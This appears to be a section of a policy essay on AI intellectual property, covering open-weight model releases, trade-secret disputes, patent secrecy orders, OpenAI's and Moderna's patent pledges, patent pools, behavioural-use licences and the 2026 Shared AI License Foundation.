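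While the leading American labs became more secretive, other companies were giving away whole models. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

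Open weights are a model's trained parameters, released for anyone to download. A company that downloads them can run the model on its own computers and adapt it to its work, but it can't tell from the weights what data the developer used or how the training went.

In the transparency index, developers with open flagship models scored higher on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Meta released Llama 4's weights but no technical report.

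A company can also publish its methods and still score badly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach a model to reason. Calvin and Leung had this kind of sharing in mind, but DeepSeek was still in the bottom half of the index.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that developers open their models as a market strategy and that competition for technological leadership is likely to sustain the practice. Foster cites critics who call much of it "open washing" because, they say, companies claim the reputation of open source without letting anyone study how their systems work. Foster accepts that many releases don't meet the formal definition of open source, but argues that even partial openness can help other firms cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up.

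Calvin and Leung's argument that openness attracts customers has therefore held up better than their argument that it attracts recruits. Amazon and Alibaba both run large cloud businesses, which can rent out the computers people need to run a free model. For a company behind the leaders, a free model may also win users who would never have paid for the second-best one. Competition seems to push the leaders towards secrecy and some of the companies behind them towards open weights.

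### Trade-secret suits

When companies stop publishing, departing employees take more valuable knowledge with them. California, home to OpenAI and Apple, doesn't generally enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employers there have to rely largely on trade-secret law to protect their methods.

The disputes Calvin and Leung knew about concerned self-driving cars. Waymo accused a former engineer of taking confidential files before joining Uber, and Uber settled in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Baidu sued a former senior vice president over secrets allegedly used at the start-up JingChi. More recently, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to learn the company's secrets. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has since sought its legal fees from xAI.

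### Secrecy orders and the cryptography findings

Governments sometimes want to keep an invention secret even when its owner doesn't. In the United States, the patent office lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency objects to disclosure, the patent office can issue a secrecy order, which bars the office from publishing the application or granting the patent. The government can also use patented inventions without the owner's permission. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 court decision under which the owner can demand payment but can't make the government stop.

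"Who Owns Artificial Intelligence?" reports that secrecy orders covered 5,792 American patent applications in 2018, more than at any time since the Cold War. The total includes orders from earlier years that were still in force. It also covers every field of technology, so it doesn't show how many of the applications concerned AI. Secrecy orders of this kind apply only to patent applications, so they don't cover a training method that a lab keeps as a trade secret.

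Security concerns also led to secrecy in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but assured the public that there was no immediate threat.

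The companies presented the decision to withhold as their own, and it was not made under a patent secrecy order. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Withholding the findings may only delay their discovery by others, since two labs working separately both found weaknesses and a third could do the same.

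## Patent pledges and pools as tools of cooperation

A company can patent a method and let others use it on certain conditions instead of keeping it secret. Calvin and Leung describe how Google, Microsoft and Facebook did this. Google let other companies use a set of its patents if they promised not to sue it over patents. In 2019 Microsoft tried to attract customers to Azure, its cloud business, by offering them access to many of its patents. Both companies could still enforce those patents against everyone else.

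Facebook's attempt with React, free software for building web pages, went badly. Under its terms, a user who sued Facebook for patent infringement would lose Facebook's patent licence. This term was already in force in October 2016, when *React's license* (2016), a blog post by a lawyer who had once advised Facebook, discussed it. In August 2017, after the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, had barred code that carried the term, Facebook defended it in *Explaining React's license* and said it would not change it. Calvin and Leung instead write that Facebook "attempted to add" a term under which users would lose their licences if they sued it over patents, and that it abandoned the plan when developers objected.

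A month later, Facebook moved React to the widely used MIT licence, conceding in *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js* that it had failed to convince developers. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so developers lost the explicit permission to use Facebook's patents along with the condition they disliked.

Some AI model licences now have similar terms. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, an AI model licence that ends if the user sues, and Nvidia plans to adopt it for several families of open models. Dolan (2026) was still answering objections in *For Approval* that August. Much of the argument was about whether a copyright suit, as opposed to a patent suit, should end the licence.

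### OpenAI's pledge

A patent pledge is a public promise by one owner to limit how it will enforce its patents. OpenAI made one on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024), although OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is now dated February 2025. OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't threaten or bring a claim against it, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

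The conditions about claims and lawsuits describe ordinary self-defence, but the condition about harm is much broader, and the pledge does not define harm. If a start-up copies a patented feature of ChatGPT, sells it at half the price and takes customers from OpenAI, it has harmed OpenAI in the everyday sense. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a critique from an American law firm, argues that the wording could cover any competitor, any critic (even an accurate one), and any supplier whose unreliable model gives bad answers to customers it shares with OpenAI. A court might prefer a narrower reading, such as fraud or hacking, because under the broad reading the pledge would protect hardly anyone who needed it.

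MBHB also doubts that the pledge binds OpenAI, because it is a statement on a website rather than a signed contract. OpenAI could withdraw it, and a company that bought the patents might not have to honour it. OpenAI also gave up little by making the pledge, since it had 11 American patents at the time, while Microsoft received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone. OpenAI has patented more since, but in a July 2026 analysis PatentVest found nothing in its portfolio on model architecture, pre-training or alignment. The patents cover product features, such as a discount for reusing the same input. If that is right, a company could train a rival to ChatGPT without relying on the pledge.

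The case for OpenAI's patent pledge is mostly about reputation. Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, thought it unclear whether the promise had legal force but said OpenAI would lose credibility by breaking it. Hughes (2024), in *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, had argued two months earlier that patenting fits well with transparency, since a patent has to be published and a trade secret doesn't. A company that publishes a method in a patent and lets others use it shares more than one that keeps the method secret. The benefit to outsiders depends on whether they can rely on the promise.

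### Can a company take a pledge back?

The closest precedent is Moderna's pledge of 8 October 2020 that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. In March 2022 Moderna updated the pledge and kept the promise for vaccines supplied to 92 low- and middle-income countries. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, which cited the original pledge in their defence.

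Pfizer and BioNTech needed Moderna's pledge to be irrevocable. According to the High Court's judgment in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), they argued that the pledge was an offer they had accepted by making vaccines, which created a contract under Massachusetts law. Alternatively, they argued that Moderna had waived its rights under American federal law. Both arguments failed, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the judge found the pledge amounted to consent under the UK's Patents Act. This consent protected Pfizer and BioNTech until Moderna withdrew it in March 2022, 14 months before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over.

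In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) objects to the judge's reason for letting Moderna withdraw its pledge. Moderna's press release ended with a standard warning about "forward-looking statements", which American listed companies use to protect themselves from shareholder suits. The judge read it as reserving Moderna's right to change its mind. Contreras thinks the warning had nothing to do with the pledge, and fears that the ruling will weaken pledges in industries from telecommunications to agriculture.

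Contreras also argues that Pfizer relied on the pledge, because it would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to owe royalties. But Pfizer and BioNTech told the court that they weren't claiming to have relied on it. The case therefore didn't involve a company that claimed to have built a product because of a pledge, and such a company might do better in court.

Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, examined OpenAI's promise in light of this ruling and found that the pledge's broad conditions about behaviour raise new problems of interpretation. The pledge has no warning about forward-looking statements, so OpenAI can't use the argument that freed Moderna. But it also has no stated duration, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI can't withdraw it at any time. Under the English judge's reasoning, which American courts don't have to follow, a developer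 would probably be safe for whatever it did before a withdrawal, provided it hadn't "harmed" OpenAI.

### How a pool works

A patent pool is firmer than a pledge because it is a contract. Several owners agree to license their patents to one another, and often to outsiders, on common terms. The idea goes back to sewing machines in the mid-19th century, according to Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation*.

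Some pools exist to collect royalties. Eight owners of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, formed the DVD6C group so that a manufacturer could get one licence instead of negotiating with each of them. MPEG LA ran profitable pools for video formats and became part of the pool operator Via in 2023. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Expands Pool-Verified SEP Data Collection* lists the H.264 video format among Via's current programmes. Loeb & Loeb's *Smart Meter Patent Pool License Program Begins* describes a pool in which 39 owners license mobile technology for electricity meters at $3 a meter. A meter manufacturer might be paying for some weak or unnecessary patents, but checking them all would be expensive.

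Other pools exist to prevent lawsuits. The Open Invention Network protects Linux, the free operating system. Its thousands of members agree not to assert patents against Linux and related software. In return, they get access to shared patents and the same promise from the other members. Google and other companies set up the Android Networked Cross-License Agreement to protect Android developers in a similar way.

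Expelling a member from a patent pool is difficult. If the member keeps its licence for products already on sale, expulsion does it little harm. If it loses the licence at once, its customers suffer too, and other companies may hesitate to join. The agreement must also specify what happens to the patents the member contributed. If the member takes them back, it will have both a grievance and patents it could use against the remaining members.

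### The ethical pool

Calvin and Leung suggest using a patent pool to spread ethical norms. A single company could refuse on moral grounds to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. Several AI developers could extend this approach by pooling their patents and agreeing on standards for how anyone may use them. Outsiders would get a licence only if they committed to the standards, and members would have to comply to stay in the pool. Calvin and Leung don't draft the standards or say who would judge a breach.

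A pool would have a clear advantage over a company's own rules, because its contract could require a member to get the other members' agreement before dropping a restriction. OpenAI needed no other company's agreement when it removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, a change noted in the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare*.

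The precedents offer little support for the ethical part of the proposal. Calvin and Leung point to pools that license the patents behind technical standards. Owners of such patents commonly have to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, whereas the purpose of an ethical pool would be to discriminate. DVD6C and similar pools are good evidence that rivals can share patents, but they didn't restrict how people used DVD players.

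The proposal also has force only if outsiders need the patents and courts uphold them. Suppose that an unlicensed company would lose $200 million if the pool sued and won, that the pool has a 50% chance of noticing the infringement, and that its patents have a 30% chance of surviving in court. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

expected cost of staying outside = 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 million = $30 million

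A company with a weapons business worth $100 million would risk an infringement suit rather than join a pool that bans weapons uses. A medical software company would join, since it would lose nothing under the ban. The pool would therefore mainly attract companies that already meant to comply. Two things make this problem worse: doubts about patent eligibility, which make patent holders less likely to win a suit, and secrecy about how models work, which makes them less likely to notice infringement.

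Patents apply only in the jurisdictions that grant them, so the pool would also need Chinese patents, and Chinese courts willing to enforce them against, say, a domestic arms maker.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Calvin and Leung warn that a joint refusal to license needs "caution and appropriate due diligence", but the US Justice Department document they cite is about refusals by a single owner. Rivals that agree to refuse face more legal risk. Regulators have been more relaxed about pools whose members remain free to license their patents separately, but a weapons maker could then approach the members one by one. Calvin and Leung raise the possibility that AI could become concentrated in fewer companies, which would make a pool easier to organise but would also make its refusals more damaging and so harder to defend.

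### Weapons makers and government access

Autonomous weapons are an unfortunate example, because the main customer for weapons, the US government, can ignore the patents. Calvin and Leung themselves cite the court decision that allows this, *Astornet v. BAE Systems* (2015).

The statute behind the case, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, also protects contractors that make or use an invention for the government with its authorization or consent. The patent owner can't sue the contractor and has to claim compensation from the government instead. In *Astornet*, the defendant companies supplied airport security equipment. An ethical pool therefore couldn't use its American patents to stop a firm from building autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, though it might still stop sales to private buyers.

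Patent pledges and pools do not oblige an AI company to share its code or model weights, or to provide its engineers' help. A developer that wants to keep its technology out of weapons can do more by refusing to supply the technology than by refusing a patent licence.

Calvin and Leung mention a Chinese law that requires network operators to give security agencies "technical support and assistance". American officials took this to mean that every Chinese company is subject to the government's direct orders, but Jack Wagner, writing in *The Diplomat*, thought the law was mainly about storing data in China and setting cybersecurity standards. Calvin and Leung call wider fears about Chinese companies acting for the state "more speculative". Because the contents of patents are already public, the law would matter most to a pool if members also shared trade secrets, which Calvin and Leung think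 they might.

### Binding licences without a pool

Schultz and Urban (2012), in *Protecting Open Innovation*, proposed a way to make defensive patent promises binding. They had noticed that companies called their patents defensive and then sold them, sometimes under pressure from investors or in bankruptcy, to owners who might use them offensively. Under their Defensive Patent License, participants license their patents to one another and accept a legal duty to keep them defensive. Later owners can't assert those patents against anyone who holds the licence. The licence addresses two of MBHB's complaints about OpenAI's pledge, that it doesn't bind OpenAI and that it may not bind a buyer.

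The licence requires each participant to commit its whole patent portfolio, which Schultz and Urban recognise as a barrier. This would be a much larger commitment for IBM than for Anthropic. The licence also cannot enforce ethical standards, because it restrains only patent aggression, so a weapons maker that never sues anyone could join.

The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* describes Responsible AI Licenses as behavioural-use licences, which restrict how people use a model or other AI product. ifrOSS, a German institute for open-source law, lists several such licences, including the BigScience RAIL License and CreativeML Open RAIL-M. These licences don't meet the standard definition of open source, which forbids limits on the purpose of use.

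Behavioural-use licences don't depend on patents, so patent eligibility is no obstacle. They rely on copyright or contract, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. They also bind only people who use the licensed model, whereas a patent can restrain a company that trains its own model from scratch. That reach is the only real advantage of using patents to restrict how AI is used. Even so, a company that wants to ban a particular use of its open-weight model can write a behavioural-use licence immediately, without first persuading its competitors to form a patent pool.

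### The Shared AI License Foundation

AI developers formed a patent pool in 2026. On 8 April the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch with Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft as founders. In *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, ip fray reported that it knew of no earlier collective licensing programme for AI patents.

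Members of SAIL license one another's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude, and on the software that supports them. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) reports that the licence excludes hardware, user applications and versions of a model built for a particular field. Each member pays $25,000 a year and no royalties. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) adds that smaller companies can get discounts and that members can't pass the licence on to others. SAIL is a patent pool in the sense used here, and CMS also counts it as one, but Scherer doesn't because it charges no royalties.

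SAIL's announcement mentions 33,000 patent families that members have filed or acquired since 2019, but the members share only those that cover foundation models. Scherer's figures show how little of the big portfolios that is:

| Member | Share of its own portfolio that would qualify | Share of all qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | – |
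| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

The SAIL patent pool resembles the third scenario in Calvin and Leung's paper, but its announcement mentions no ethical conditions. The stated aims are lower legal costs and faster development. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but didn't want to admit anyone with "a history of not respecting IP rights". This requirement sets a standard of conduct, but one that protects patent owners. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer practising in China, has urged the Chinese government to set up its own pool. Two national pools might reduce lawsuits within each country, but companies in one pool could still sue companies in the other.

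SAIL is modelled on the Open Invention Network, and it will need many more members to work as well as that network does. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not members at the launch, so Anthropic's membership did not protect it from Google's transformer patent. Membership also could not prevent Flinn's suit against Anthropic that November, because a pool covers only its members' patents. If a member sells a patent to a patent assertion company, the other members should still be safe, because the buyer of an American patent normally has to respect licences already granted. Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members in late May.

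### Access and licence fees

A pool like SAIL could make AI cheaper to develop. A start-up with no patents can use IBM's and Microsoft's for $25,000 a year or less, while a single patent dispute typically costs millions. IBM contributes about 200 times as many qualifying patents as Anthropic and gets no royalties for the difference. A university laboratory might find even the membership fee hard to justify, and only members get a licence.

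A pool that charges royalties could have the opposite effect. If developers needed its patents, its members could set one price for everyone and collect it from smaller competitors. Royalty pools may be coming to the equipment around AI. Scherer (2026), in *IP licensing and business*, reported in July that the pool operator Sisvel was preparing programmes for AI networking and optical communications. Calvin and Leung mention that MPEG LA made money for its members, but they don't discuss what a pool of AI patents might charge or who could afford to join.
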